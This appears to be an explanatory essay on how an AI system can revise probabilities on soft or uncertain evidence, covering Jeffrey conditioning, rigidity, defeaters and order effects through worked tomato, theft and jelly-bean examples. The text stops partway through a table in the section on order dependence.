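# How an AI should update on uncertain evidence, and how the order of evidence can manipulate it

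## What uncertain evidence is, and why ordinary conditioning cannot use it directly

Uncertain evidence, or soft evidence, is information that changes the probability of a proposition without making it certain. Suppose an AI assistant sorts tomatoes, and an image classifier labels the next one "red, 0.8". The assistant has to revise its other beliefs, such as whether the tomato is ripe. But conditioning, the standard rule for revising beliefs in probability theory, accepts only certainties as input, and the assistant is not certain of the colour. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several rules for this problem since the 1960s. These rules can give different answers to the same report. Under some of them, the final belief also depends on the order in which the evidence arrives, so a source that controls the order has some control over the belief.

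### Conditioning on certainties

Probability here means degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For an AI system one can think of the numbers from which it computes its predictions and choices. Suppose that the assistant's beliefs about the next tomato match the make-up of a crate of 100:

| | Ripe | Not ripe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not red | 10 | 70 | 80 |
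| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Its probability for "ripe" is then 0.25 and for "red" 0.2. The propositions "red" and "not red" form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The conditional probability of A given E is the share of the E-cases in which A also holds:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

So P(ripe | red) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and P(ripe | not red) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125.

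Conditioning is the rule that turns these conditional probabilities into new beliefs. Once the assistant learns E and nothing more, its new probability for A is its old P(A | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps: setting the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. If the assistant learns that the tomato is red, it sets the lower row to zero, and the 15 and the 5 become 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, because learning that the tomato is red gives no reason to favour one red case over the other. Stephen Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls the rule rigid because it fixes the probability of E at 1 and preserves all probabilities conditional on E. A proposition that the updater comes to treat as certain in this way is called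 hard evidence.

Odds often make the arithmetic easier. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. The odds that a tomato from the crate is ripe start at 25 to 75, or 1 to 3, and learning that it is red raises them to 3 to 1. The ratio of new odds to old odds is the Bayes factor, here 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that for a hypothesis and its negation this number equals a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the crate, 15 of the 25 ripe tomatoes are red (0.6) and 5 of the 75 unripe ones are (about 0.067), so the ratio is 9. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior belief, so it does not depend on how common ripe tomatoes are. If half the tomatoes were ripe,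 with the same share of red among ripe and among unripe, learning that one was red would raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1.

Conditioning is indifferent to order. Conditioning on E and then on F gives the first line below, and conditioning on F and then on E gives the second:

[P(A and E and F) / P(E)] ÷ [P(E and F) / P(E)] = P(A and E and F) / P(E and F)

[P(A and F and E) / P(F)] ÷ [P(F and E) / P(F)] = P(A and E and F) / P(E and F)

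Two updates that agree in this way commute, meaning that they lead to the same result in either order. Suppose 30 of the 100 tomatoes are fragrant, and 15 of those are ripe. Suppose also that 10 are both red and fragrant, and 9 of those are ripe. An assistant that learns "red" first raises its probability of ripeness from 0.25 to 0.75, then to 0.9 when it learns "fragrant". If it learns "fragrant" first, it goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.9. The Bayes factor is 9 for "red" and 3 for "fragrant" in either order, because scent and colour in this crate are independent given ripeness. When two pieces of evidence overlap, the updater has to calculate the factor of the later one given the earlier one. A second message that merely copies the first, for example, has a factor of 1. The size of each step may then depend on the order, but the final probability does not.

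Conditioning also meets a requirement on how beliefs at different times fit together. The martingale condition is the requirement that present belief equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold later, with each later belief weighted by the present probability of coming to hold it. Before it learns the colour, the assistant expects to end at 0.75 with probability 0.2 and at 0.125 with probability 0.8:

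0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

That is already its current probability. The same holds for any hypothesis A and any partition, because the parts of A in the different cells add up to A. The condition allows large changes in probability, such as the jump from 0.25 to 0.75, but the expected change must be zero. An assistant that expects its probability after the look to be 0.4, averaged over both colours, should not have a probability of 0.25 now. The condition doesn't involve certainties, so one can also impose it on an agent that never conditions, and philosophers defend it with a separate betting argument.

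### Where conditioning has nothing to work on

The classifier's output doesn't make the assistant certain of anything new that it can express with its vocabulary of "red", "ripe", "fragrant" and their combinations. The assistant could round 0.8 up to 1 and condition on "red", but that overstates the evidence, and the mistake would be permanent. Conditioning rescales the probabilities of the remaining possibilities and cannot raise a probability of zero, so "red" would stay at 1 even if a better camera later showed the tomato to be green. Ignoring the output until it reaches certainty is safer, but it discards nearly everything a classifier can contribute.

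The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, distinguish two ways conditioning can fail to apply. First, evidence may change the probability of E without making E certain, as when a detective learns that the murderer was probably a woman. Second, E may have occurred but nobody thought of it beforehand, so no one has a value for P(E) or P(A and E), which the formula requires.

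Their example of changed odds is a half-recognised voice. A listener knows that the radio is about to play a recording of Shakespeare, read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* retells the case with figures. The probability of Gielgud is about 0.5 before the recording starts and about 0.9 once the listener has heard the voice. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but Jeffrey argues that hardly anyone could describe it in a sentence to condition on, or even recognise that sentence if someone else produced it. He does not think this inability makes the listener irrational. People identify friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

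The surgical report illustrates the unanticipated kind. A team plans to try a new operation three times and has assigned probabilities to the eight possible sequences of success and failure. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The team may trust this completely, but it can't use the report to rule out any of the eight sequences, because the report is about other operations. Diaconis and Zabell name four ways forward. The team could start afresh with new probabilities, work out in retrospect what it would have expected of such a report and then condition on the report, assume that the order of successes carries no information, or use Jeffrey's rule. They work through Jeffrey's rule. Because the colleague said nothing about the order in which successes will come, the team can group the sequences by number of successes (none,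 one, two or three) and set new probabilities for the four groups without changing the relative probabilities within each group.

Conditioning can still be applied in principle, because the assistant did learn for certain that the classifier's output was 0.8. It could condition on that if its vocabulary included propositions about outputs. *Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2010) examines what this requires. In the paper's example, a Japanese academic, Kotaro, hears about a job in Britain by telephone from a department chair with a thick Irish accent, and hangs up thinking it somewhat more likely than before that he has the post. To treat this as conditioning, the modeller has to replace two possibilities, "appointed" and "not appointed", with every combination of these and the sounds Kotaro might have heard. Kotaro would need a prior probability for each combination,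 including those involving accents he had never imagined. Dietrich and colleagues accept that such a model can be useful as a fiction, but they object that it credits him with opinions he never had.

How hard it is to estimate what a source would send in each case depends on the source. If someone has run the classifier on thousands of labelled photographs, the assistant can look up how often an output near 0.8 occurs for red objects and how often for others, so conditioning on the output is natural. A sentence such as "I'm fairly sure it was red", from an agent the assistant has never dealt with, comes with no such record. Whether a report counts as hard or soft therefore depends partly on the receiver. The same message is hard evidence about what the source sent and soft evidence about the colour, and a system can use it as hard evidence only if it already has probabilities for what the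 source would send in each case.

### Three forms of soft report

Even a receiver that accepts soft evidence still has to settle what "red, 0.8" means. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, treat the specification of uncertain evidence as a question of its own, separate from the question of how to revise on it. The number might be a new probability: all things considered, "red" should now stand at 0.8. It might instead be a strength: the image favours "red" by 4 to 1, whatever one thought before. For the assistant the difference is large. Its old odds on "red" were 1 to 4, and a factor of 4 brings them to even, so on the second reading "red" ends at 0.5. If the image bears on ripeness only through colour, the new probability of "ripe" is:

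- with "now 0.8": 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625
- with "4 to 1 in favour": 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375

In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Bart Jacobs (2019) gives a medical example in which the gap is wider. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Someone reads a patient's result in the dark and is 80% sure that it was positive. If the 80% is the new probability that the result was positive, the patient has about a 12% chance of having the disease. If it is instead the strength of the evidence, 4 to 1 in favor of a positive result, the chance is only about 3%. The second figure is lower because a positive result had a prior probability of roughly 6%, which evidence of 4 to 1 raises to only about 20%. Jacobs treats the two readings as different tasks. The first corrects one's beliefs to fit a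 new state of affairs, and the second factors in a further piece of evidence. He admits that this distinction is vague guidance for choosing between them.

Chan and Darwiche, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, distinguish the effect of evidence from its strength. A new probability specifies the effect of the evidence once the receiver has accepted it, so it already includes somebody's earlier belief, while a strength does not. For a classifier, the earlier belief comes from the training images. If half of them were red and the outputs match real frequencies, an output of 0.8 amounts to evidence of 4 to 1. If only a fifth were red, the image must have moved the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a factor of 16. The assistant cannot tell from the 0.8 alone which strength of evidence it has received.

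Scientific measurements can be ambiguous in the same way. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, consider a ball that took 0.5 seconds to fall, "plus or minus 0.05". This may describe a probability distribution for the real time, or it may mean that the instrument read 0.5 and that 0.05 is how far its readings scatter around the real time. The two interpretations lead to different estimates of gravity. Munk and colleagues add that in physics the first would usually be right when the uncertainty comes from external data, but that researchers appear to use the second more often.

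Other reports constrain an average or a conditional probability, rather than giving a new probability for a proposition or a strength. A grower might tell the assistant that the tomatoes in this crate weigh 120 grams on average, or that a red one from this field is ripe nine times in ten. Dietrich and colleagues represent an input to belief revision as the set of belief states compatible with it. For hard evidence, these are the states in which E has probability 1, and for "now 0.8", they are the states in which "red" has probability 0.8. The framework also allows looser inputs, such as "A is at least 90% probable" or "A and B are positively correlated". A strength is harder to express as a fixed set, because the probability that results from "4 to 1" depends on the receiver's prior probability.

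Each form calls for its own rule. Jeffrey conditioning takes new probabilities on a partition, and the virtual evidence method takes strengths. Munk and colleagues use the same pairing, and for a report that gives a conditional distribution they use a third rule, which treats the report as an event with its own likelihood. A constraint is the hardest form to use, because many belief states usually satisfy it. The assistant could meet the grower's figure of nine in ten by moving 3 of the 5 red unripe tomatoes to red and ripe, which leaves the probability of "red" at 0.2. It could instead shrink the red unripe group until the ratio was right, but that would lower the probability of "red" to about 0.17, although the grower said nothing about how many tomatoes are red. Maximum-entropy updating chooses the distribution closest to the old beliefs among all those that satisfy the constraint.

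## Jeffrey conditioning and the rigidity condition

Jeffrey conditioning is the rule for updating on a report that gives new probabilities on a partition, such as "red now has probability 0.8". Richard Jeffrey published it in 1965, and philosophers also call it probability kinematics. The agent combines its old beliefs with the new probabilities for the partition to get a new probability for every other proposition. The calculation is short, but it assumes the rigidity condition, and most of the dispute about the rule concerns when that condition holds.

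### Deriving the rule

Write "old" for probabilities before the evidence and "new" for probabilities after it. By the law of total probability, an agent can find its probability for A by going through the cells of any partition E1, ..., En and adding up the parts of A that lie in each:

new(A) = new(A | E1) × new(E1) + ... + new(A | En) × new(En)

This holds for every probability distribution, however the agent came by it. The soft evidence fixes the values new(E1), ..., new(En), but it leaves open the conditional probabilities new(A | E1), ..., new(A | En). The rigidity condition fills the gap by requiring that these stay as they were: new(A | Ei) = old(A | Ei), for every proposition A and every cell Ei. Substituting the old values gives Jeffrey's formula:

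new(A) = old(A | E1) × new(E1) + ... + old(A | En) × new(En)

Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey conditioning in which one cell receives probability 1. If new(E1) = 1, every other term is zero and new(A) = old(A | E1). Jeffrey says that conditioning on E is right exactly when E has become certain and the probabilities conditional on E have not changed. Jeffrey conditioning requires only the second condition, rigidity. Richard Bradley, in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), also treats rigidity as the condition for both rules, and adds that Jeffrey denied that it holds in general.

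Diaconis and Zabell illustrate the rule with a theft. One of four suspects, a, b, c and d, is the thief, and each starts with probability 0.25. Suspects a and b are left-handed, while c and d are right-handed. Evidence then raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8. Given that the thief is left-handed, a and b are still equally likely, so each gets half of 0.8. Suspects c and d split the remaining 0.2 in the same way. The new probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and they determine the probability of any other claim about which suspect is the thief. For example, if a, b and c were the only suspects with a key to the building, the probability that the thief had a key rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

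Jacobs describes the rule as a mixture of ordinary updates. The investigators condition once on "left-handed", which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, and once on "right-handed", which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. They then average the two results with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

The partition may have more than two cells. The philosopher Jason Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, adapts an example of Jeffrey's in which a pathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour under a microscope. Before looking, she gives probability 0.5 to one kind of cancer, 0.25 to another and 0.25 to a benign tumour. The patient's chances of survival given these diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. After looking, she changes her probabilities for the diagnoses to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. She keeps the three survival rates and weights them by the new probabilities, so the patient's overall chance of survival rises from 0.575 to about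 0.68.

### What rigidity asserts

Rigidity means that the evidence affects other probabilities only by changing the probabilities in the partition. The pathologist may learn which tumour the patient has by looking at the sample, but rigidity requires that she learn nothing more about survival given the diagnosis. If the cells also look unusually aggressive for their type, 0.4 is no longer the right survival rate for the first diagnosis, and the formula gives the wrong answer.

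Rigidity is easier to check in an equivalent form if one can assign a probability to the evidence itself. It holds for a cell when the evidence is equally probable in every possibility inside that cell. In the theft, a witness's glimpse of a left hand must be as likely if a is the thief as if b is. Suppose the witness also had an impression of someone tall, and that a is tall and b is short. The probability of "left-handed" may still be 0.8, but it should no longer be divided equally between a and b. Perhaps a should have 0.6 and b 0.2.

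The formula cannot reveal this mistake, because its inputs are the old distribution and the pair 0.8 and 0.2, which are the same whether or not the witness noticed the thief's height. Both 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 are valid probability distributions in which "left-handed" has probability 0.8. Choosing between them requires knowing what the evidence was and how it came about.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive the main tenets of Bayesianism from the norm that an agent should minimise the inaccuracy of its beliefs. They find that Jeffrey conditioning violates this norm unless one also assumes rigidity, and that without this assumption the norm leads to a different update rule. Accuracy arguments therefore don't establish rigidity either, and it has to be justified by the details of each case.

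Hard evidence raises the same problem, as an example from Yablo shows. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and someone has bet that all three land heads. Suppose a sign tells the bettor only that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. Three equally likely outcomes remain for those two coins, and both are heads in one of them. Cleo's coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability of winning is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Now suppose the bettor instead sees one of Al's and Betty's coins land heads, but can't tell whose it is, and a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin and Cleo's each have an even chance of heads, so the probability of winning is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In both cases the bettor has become certain that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. Conditioning on that proposition alone gives 1/6 in both, which is wrong in the second case because seeing the coin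 also changed the relative probabilities of the different ways the proposition could be true.

The standard remedy is to condition on a fuller description of how the evidence arrived. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this, but doubts that people can usually give such a description, and develops a rule that lets the conditional probabilities change. An AI system may be better able than a person to give the description, because its designers can often log which sensor or message produced a belief.

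If designers have test data for a classifier, they can also check rigidity directly by comparing how often the classifier gives an output near 0.8 for photographs of ripe red tomatoes and of unripe red tomatoes. If the rates differ, the output carries information about ripeness beyond colour, and a Jeffrey update on "red" and "not red" will lose or distort that information. Designers can't run this check on a one-off remark from an unfamiliar agent.

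### Why the partition has to come first

Rigidity is relative to a partition. If two distributions give positive probability to the same possibilities, a change of belief from one to the other is rigid with respect to at least one partition. The simplest such partition puts each possibility in its own cell. Conditional probabilities within a cell then can't change, because each cell contains only one possibility.

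A coarser partition is usually enough. We can find one by dividing each possibility's new probability by its old one and grouping the possibilities with equal ratios. Within a group, every probability has changed by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. In the original theft case, the ratios are 1.6 for a and b and 0.4 for c and d, which gives the partition by handedness. After the witness's impression of height, the ratios are 2.4 for a, 0.8 for b, and 0.4 for c and d, so the change is rigid on the three-cell partition "a", "b", "c or d", but not on handedness. Statisticians call such a partition sufficient because its new probabilities are enough to recover the whole new distribution.

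The result makes the rule very easy to satisfy, because an agent that may choose the partition afterwards can move from any distribution to nearly any other and call the move Jeffrey conditioning. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), concludes that the rule is vacuous without an account of which partition an experience affects and what values it should give the cells. He calls this the inputs problem. For example, Jeffrey's formula allows someone who smells strawberries to become more confident in Marxism, as long as the update is rigid on a partition that includes Marxism.

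Jeffrey was willing to leave the choice of inputs to skill. He thought that pathologists learn in training how to turn what they see in stained cells into sensible probabilities, and that a theory of rational belief has nothing to add to that training. According to Konek, the philosopher David Christensen objected that this leaves an important part of justification outside the theory. Weisberg agrees, because the strawberry-smelling Marxist is surely doing something wrong.

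One can accept much of Jeffrey's view and still ask more of a machine than he did. Training can supply the probabilities, but somebody has to choose the labels, and in practice the labels are the partition. If a classifier distinguishes only "red" from "not red", the system updates on those two cells, whatever else is in the picture. The rule constrains the system only if the designers fix the partition before the evidence arrives and then hold the system to it. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a strange change of belief is an error or a legitimate update on a partition that nobody wrote down.

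### Conditioning in a larger space

A better-informed observer might be able to describe an agent's Jeffrey conditioning as ordinary conditioning. As in the case of Kotaro's telephone call, the observer would add propositions about the evidence, condition on one of them, and then ignore the additions. Jeffrey called this superconditioning.

Diaconis and Zabell proved when such a description exists, in a theorem that *Superconditioning* (2024) and Konek both take up. It exists exactly when there is some fixed number b such that, for every proposition X,

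new(X) ≤ b × old(X)

So no proposition may become more than b times as probable as it was. One can see why the condition is enough by building the larger space. Add a proposition S, "the signal arrives", and let its probability in each possibility w be

P(S | w) = new(w) / (b × old(w))

The bound guarantees that this is never above 1. The overall probability of S is 1/b, and conditioning on S gives each possibility w the probability new(w). In the example of the left-handed thief, b can be 1.6. The signal is certain to arrive if suspect a or suspect b is the thief, and has probability 0.25 if c or d is. Its overall probability is 0.625, so conditioning on it raises the probability of a and of b from 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4, and lowers that of c and of d from 0.25 to 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1.

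The bound is also necessary. Conditioning on S divides by P(S), so no probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/P(S).

With finitely many possibilities, the theorem excludes only changes that raise something from probability zero, because otherwise a largest ratio of new to old probability always exists. The bound matters more for continuous quantities. Suppose a system estimates a temperature with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one degree, then widens it to two degrees around the same centre. The ratio of the new curve to the old grows without limit in the tails, so no b exists, and no signal could have produced this change by conditioning.

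The theorem shows that Jeffrey conditioning and ordinary conditioning are closer than they look, but it does not justify any particular update. One can build a signal for the Marxist's change of mind as easily as for the investigators'. The probabilities in the construction come from the change itself, so the signal explains the change only if someone has independent reason to accept those probabilities.

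The test is stricter when it covers everything a source might report, rather than a single report. According to Munk and colleagues, the distributions that a source supplies fit the receiver's existing model only if one set of probabilities for the source's reports yields all of them by Bayes' theorem. The distributions, weighted by how often each report arrives, must then average out to the receiver's prior, as the martingale condition requires. Suppose that a classifier only ever gives "red" a probability of 0.6 or 0.8, while the assistant's prior for "red" is 0.2. Either report alone could fit the assistant's model, but the full set can't, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.2. Either the classifier or the prior is therefore wrong about this crate.

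Munk and colleagues also prove that if a source always reports a quantity with the same variance, that variance can't exceed the variance the receiver started with. They warn that a full check of consistency is usually infeasible, so one can detect some inconsistencies but seldom confirm that there are none. Partial checks are still worth running, since a designer can easily compare a classifier's average output over a few hundred cases with the prior.

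### The red jelly bean

Weisberg's best-known objection is about evidence that later turns out to be untrustworthy. Someone sees what looks like a red jelly bean and becomes confident that it is red, then notices that the lamps in the room give a red light. This discovery should undo the gain in confidence. It removes the reason for thinking the bean is red, but it isn't evidence that the bean is some other colour, since the lighting is unrelated to the bean's actual colour. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

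In Weisberg's example, the look raises the probability of "red bean" from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose also that one room in a hundred has red light, and that the light's colour is unrelated to the bean's colour. The second column below gives the beliefs before the look, and the third gives the result of Jeffrey conditioning on "red bean" and "other bean". The rule multiplies both red-bean entries by 9 and divides both other-bean entries by 9.

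| | Before the look | Jeffrey update on colour alone | Jeffrey update on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red light | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Red bean, ordinary light | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Other bean, red light | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| Other bean, ordinary light | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.019 |
| Probability of a red bean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
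| Probability of a red bean, given red light | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the person now learns that the light is red and conditions on that, the third column gives 0.009 / 0.010 = 0.9. The person is then as confident that the bean is red as they were before noticing the lamps.

No choice of numbers would have helped. Before the look, colour and lighting are independent, so the probability of red light is the same given a red bean as given a bean of any other colour. Rigidity keeps both conditional probabilities unchanged, so they are still equal after the update, and colour and lighting are still independent. But looking at the bean should make them dependent, because once the person has seen something red, "red bean" and "red light" are competing explanations of what they saw.

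Weisberg argues that updating on a more cautious proposition, such as "the bean looks red to me" rather than "the bean is red", doesn't avoid defeaters. For example, a neurology laboratory might telephone to say that one is a poor judge of one's own colour experiences. His argument assumes holism, the thesis that for every belief based on experience, some background belief could undermine it. This thesis is strong but widely held, and he does not try to defend it. An AI system has a better fallback than a person because it can condition on the logged output of its classifier. Logs can be corrupted too, but for many purposes a designer can ignore that possibility, unlike the possibility of bad lighting.

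The fourth column shows the probabilities the look should have produced, assuming that in red light every bean looks as red as a red bean does in ordinary light. It matches the third column for the red beans, including their overall probability of 0.9, and differs only for the other beans. If the bean isn't red, red light is now the most likely reason it looked red, so most of the remaining 0.1 should go to the case where the bean isn't red and the light is. Learning about the lamps then returns the probability of a red bean to its starting value, 0.009 / 0.09 = 0.1.

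A careless update on colour alone can give an absurd result even if nobody mentions the lamps. Suppose a sorting robot with the beliefs in the second column looks at three different beans, each drawn at random from a large stock, and all three look red. If it makes a Jeffrey update on the colour of each bean, it ends with probability 0.9 that each is red and leaves the probability of red light at 0.01. Yet three red beans in a row are very unlikely when only one in ten in the stock is red, and a red lamp would explain why all three look red. On the assumptions of the fourth column, each red-looking bean multiplies the odds of red light by nearly 10. After the third, the probability of red light is about 0.9, and the probability that any given bean is red is only about 0.18. A robot that updates only on colour can never learn from its camera that something is wrong with the light.

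### Updating one proposition at a time

In *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014), the philosopher Lydia McGrew objects that Weisberg demands too much, because his argument assumes that a single partition, "red bean" or "other bean", is rigid for the agent's whole distribution. She argues that updating a particular proposition requires only that its probability, conditional on the partition, has stayed the same. She recommends a more modest project in which each update targets a chosen proposition.

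Looking at the bean might make someone expect a cherry flavour. If flavour depends only on colour in this scene, the look hasn't changed the probability of each flavour given the bean's colour, so the person can use the formula for flavour. But the look has changed the probability of red light given the bean's colour, so the person shouldn't use this partition to work out the probability of red light.

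This is a sound defence of the rule, because it is what the derivation allows, but it creates difficulties in designing a machine. The system needs to know which partitions are safe for each question, and Jeffrey's formula doesn't contain that information. Answers from different partitions may also be inconsistent. Suppose the robot raises the probability of "red light" to 0.09 by some separate route but keeps the old figure of 0.01 for red light given either colour of bean. Those conditional probabilities imply an overall probability of 0.01, so the robot now holds two incompatible beliefs about the light. Designers would have to record which conditional probabilities each update had made obsolete. McGrew grants that the inputs problem and the problem about order remain, and holds that they become more pressing once we recognise the role of background information.

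### A finer partition

The fourth column of the table is itself a Jeffrey update. Its partition is the four combinations of colour and lighting, and the update is rigid relative to that partition. According to this reply, Weisberg misused the rule by applying it to a partition that fails the rigidity condition, so his example does not show a defect in the rule.

Brian Miller gives a related defense of the Bayesian account. He argues that conditioning is only one part of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. In *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019), he also considers a rival rule designed to let experiences create new defeaters. He argues that this rule is a special case of Jeffrey conditioning and is therefore also rigid.

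The reply is correct about the mathematics, but Weisberg anticipated it, and his answer has some force. If one may always refine the partition until the result looks right, the choice of partition determines the result and the rule contributes almost nothing. In the example, the camera supplied only the number 0.9. The figures 0.081 and 0.019 came from a view about how beans look under red lamps, which someone needed before the rule could be useful. A designer who has put that view into numbers could also enter it as a likelihood, or condition on the camera's output.

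Each additional yes-or-no defeater also doubles the number of cells. A system that allows for red light, a dirty lens and a tampered image needs sixteen cells to judge whether a bean is red, and the evidence has to supply a new probability for each. If holism is right, no finite list of defeaters is complete. That seems a weaker objection in engineering than in philosophy, since a sorting machine with three known ways to fail can be useful without allowing for every possible one. But its designers should expect it to remain confident when it fails in a way they didn't list.

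### Konek's alternative

Konek accepts Weisberg's criticism and replaces the rule. His version, which he calls J-Kon, does not take the immediate effect of an experience at face value. The agent asks instead how likely it was to have just this experience in each of the possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things might be, such as "red bean and red light". It then multiplies the old probability of each world by that estimated chance and rescales:

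new(w) = chance(w) × old(w) / (the sum of chance × old over all worlds)

The formula is Bayes' theorem. The new part is that the agent need not have had any opinion about the experience beforehand. It may form the estimates after the experience, or change its beliefs as if it had formed them.

In Konek's main example, a train passenger feels a tingling in the left arm and panics, which raises the passenger's probability of a heart attack from 0.001 to 0.99. Unknown to the passenger, an hour of leaning on the left elbow may have pinched a nerve. The probability of having leaned was 0.5, independent of any heart attack. If the passenger accepts the 0.99 and makes a Jeffrey update on "heart attack", the probability stays at 0.99 even after a stranger points out the leaning.

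Under J-Kon, the passenger estimates the probability of such an experience as 0.99 given a heart attack, 0.1 given a leaned-on elbow and no heart attack, and 0.01 given neither. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these estimates and rescaling raises the probability of a heart attack to about 0.018 and that of having leaned on the elbow to about 0.9. When the stranger speaks, the probability of a heart attack falls to about 0.01. It stays above the original 0.001 because, on these estimates, a tingling arm is about ten times as likely with a heart attack as with a pinched nerve alone.

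Konek also works out when his rule agrees with Jeffrey's. The chance of the experience must be the same throughout each cell of the partition, and across cells it must be proportional to the factor by which each cell's probability changed. The pathologist's shift to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 meets both requirements if the chance of such a view is 0.3 with either cancer and 0.9 with a benign tumour. If she thinks the chance is 0.6 with the first cancer, she can keep her partition but should end at 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. If the chance varies within a cell, as in the elbow case, she needs a different partition.

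Small chances of error can matter a great deal. In another of Konek's examples, a patient who thought her HIV test had a probability of about 0.05 of being positive reads the result as positive. If she is sure to read correctly, she can be certain that the result is positive. But if there is one chance in a hundred that nerves would make her misread a negative result, the probability that it is positive is only 0.84.

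J-Kon also lets later evidence bear on the reliability of earlier evidence. Konek describes someone who tosses an old coin in the dark. The first toss looks vaguely like heads, so the tosser's probability that it was heads becomes 0.8. The second toss looks vaguely like tails, which raises the probability that the first was heads to about 0.94. The tosser reasons that someone who couldn't see well enough to tell the sides apart would probably have had the same impression twice, so the different impressions suggest that there is just enough light to distinguish them.

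His argument for the rule is based on the accuracy of a whole sequence of beliefs. If an agent's sequence could not have come from J-Kon, some sequence that could have come from it is more accurate in expectation, whatever the true chances are. No sequence that follows J-Kon has this defect. The proof assumes finitely many possibilities, all with positive probability at the start, and a standard class of measures of inaccuracy. The argument supports having some set of chance estimates behind one's changes of belief, but not any particular set.

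The rule requires a designer to estimate how probable the evidence was in every world. Where test data exist, designers can measure these chances, and J-Kon is then equivalent to conditioning on the classifier's output. Its distinctive use is for evidence without a track record, where the estimates are hardest to make. Konek relies on trained skill to supply them, as Jeffrey did for his inputs. He answers the worry that the rule is too demanding to compute by arguing that a set of estimates can be checked for consistency with one or two linear programs, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of worlds is a more serious obstacle. Thirty yes-or-no questions give about a billion worlds, so a real system would have to assume that most of the questions have no bearing on the evidence.

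Letting a system make its estimates after the fact is also risky, because it could choose them to justify nearly any conclusion. For almost any change of belief among finitely many worlds, the proof of the larger-space theorem constructs a set of chances that would justify the change. Konek requires new estimates to be consistent with earlier ones and with the agent's beliefs about objective chances, but many sets of estimates meet that requirement. To keep the system from choosing estimates to fit a conclusion, its designers would have to fix the estimates, or the procedure that generates them, before the evidence comes in.

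## Why the order of Jeffrey updates matters

Jeffrey's formula covers a single update, so an AI system that receives a stream of reports has to apply it repeatedly, each time to the beliefs from the previous update. The final beliefs often depend on the order of the updates, which doesn't happen when conditioning on certainties. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this order dependence is a fault in the rule.

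### Two reports on the same partition

Take the assistant with the crate of tomatoes, and suppose it receives "red is now 0.8" and then "red is now 0.6". The 0.8 raises its probability of "ripe" from 0.25 to 0.625. Because that update was rigid, the probability of "ripe" is still 0.75 given red and 0.125 given not red, and the next update uses the same two figures:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

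The assistant would also have reached 0.5 if it had never received the 0.8. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, it ends with 0.8 for "red" and 0.625 for "ripe". On a single partition, the latest report replaces all the earlier ones, even if there were a thousand and they all agreed.

Replacement is right when each report already includes the earlier evidence. If a forecaster says at breakfast that the chance of rain is 80%, then says at noon that it is 60%, the new figure is meant to replace the old one. Replacement is a mistake when the numbers come from two cameras that looked at the tomato separately, because the assistant then discards one camera's evidence. Munk and colleagues mention, without working it out, that one could combine conflicting reports into a mixture instead of applying them one after the other. An equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.7 in either order. But if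 both cameras report 0.8, the mixture leaves "red" at 0.8, even though two agreeing reports should be stronger evidence than one.

Certainties are an exception. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) defines Jeffrey conditioning so that a cell can receive a positive new probability only if its old probability was positive. Once a report has set the probability of "red" to 1, a later report that sets it to 0.6 has no defined result, because "not red" would have to rise from 0 to 0.4. In the opposite order, both updates work and "red" ends at 1.

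### When order makes no difference

The order of reports on different partitions does not always matter, as the theft example shows. Suspects a and b are left-handed, c and d are right-handed, and a report has raised the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8. Suppose a and c are women, b and d are men, and another report sets the probability that the thief is a woman at 0.7.

| Suspect | Start | After "left-handed, 0.8" alone | After "woman, 0.7" alone | After both, in either order |
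|---|---|---|---|---|
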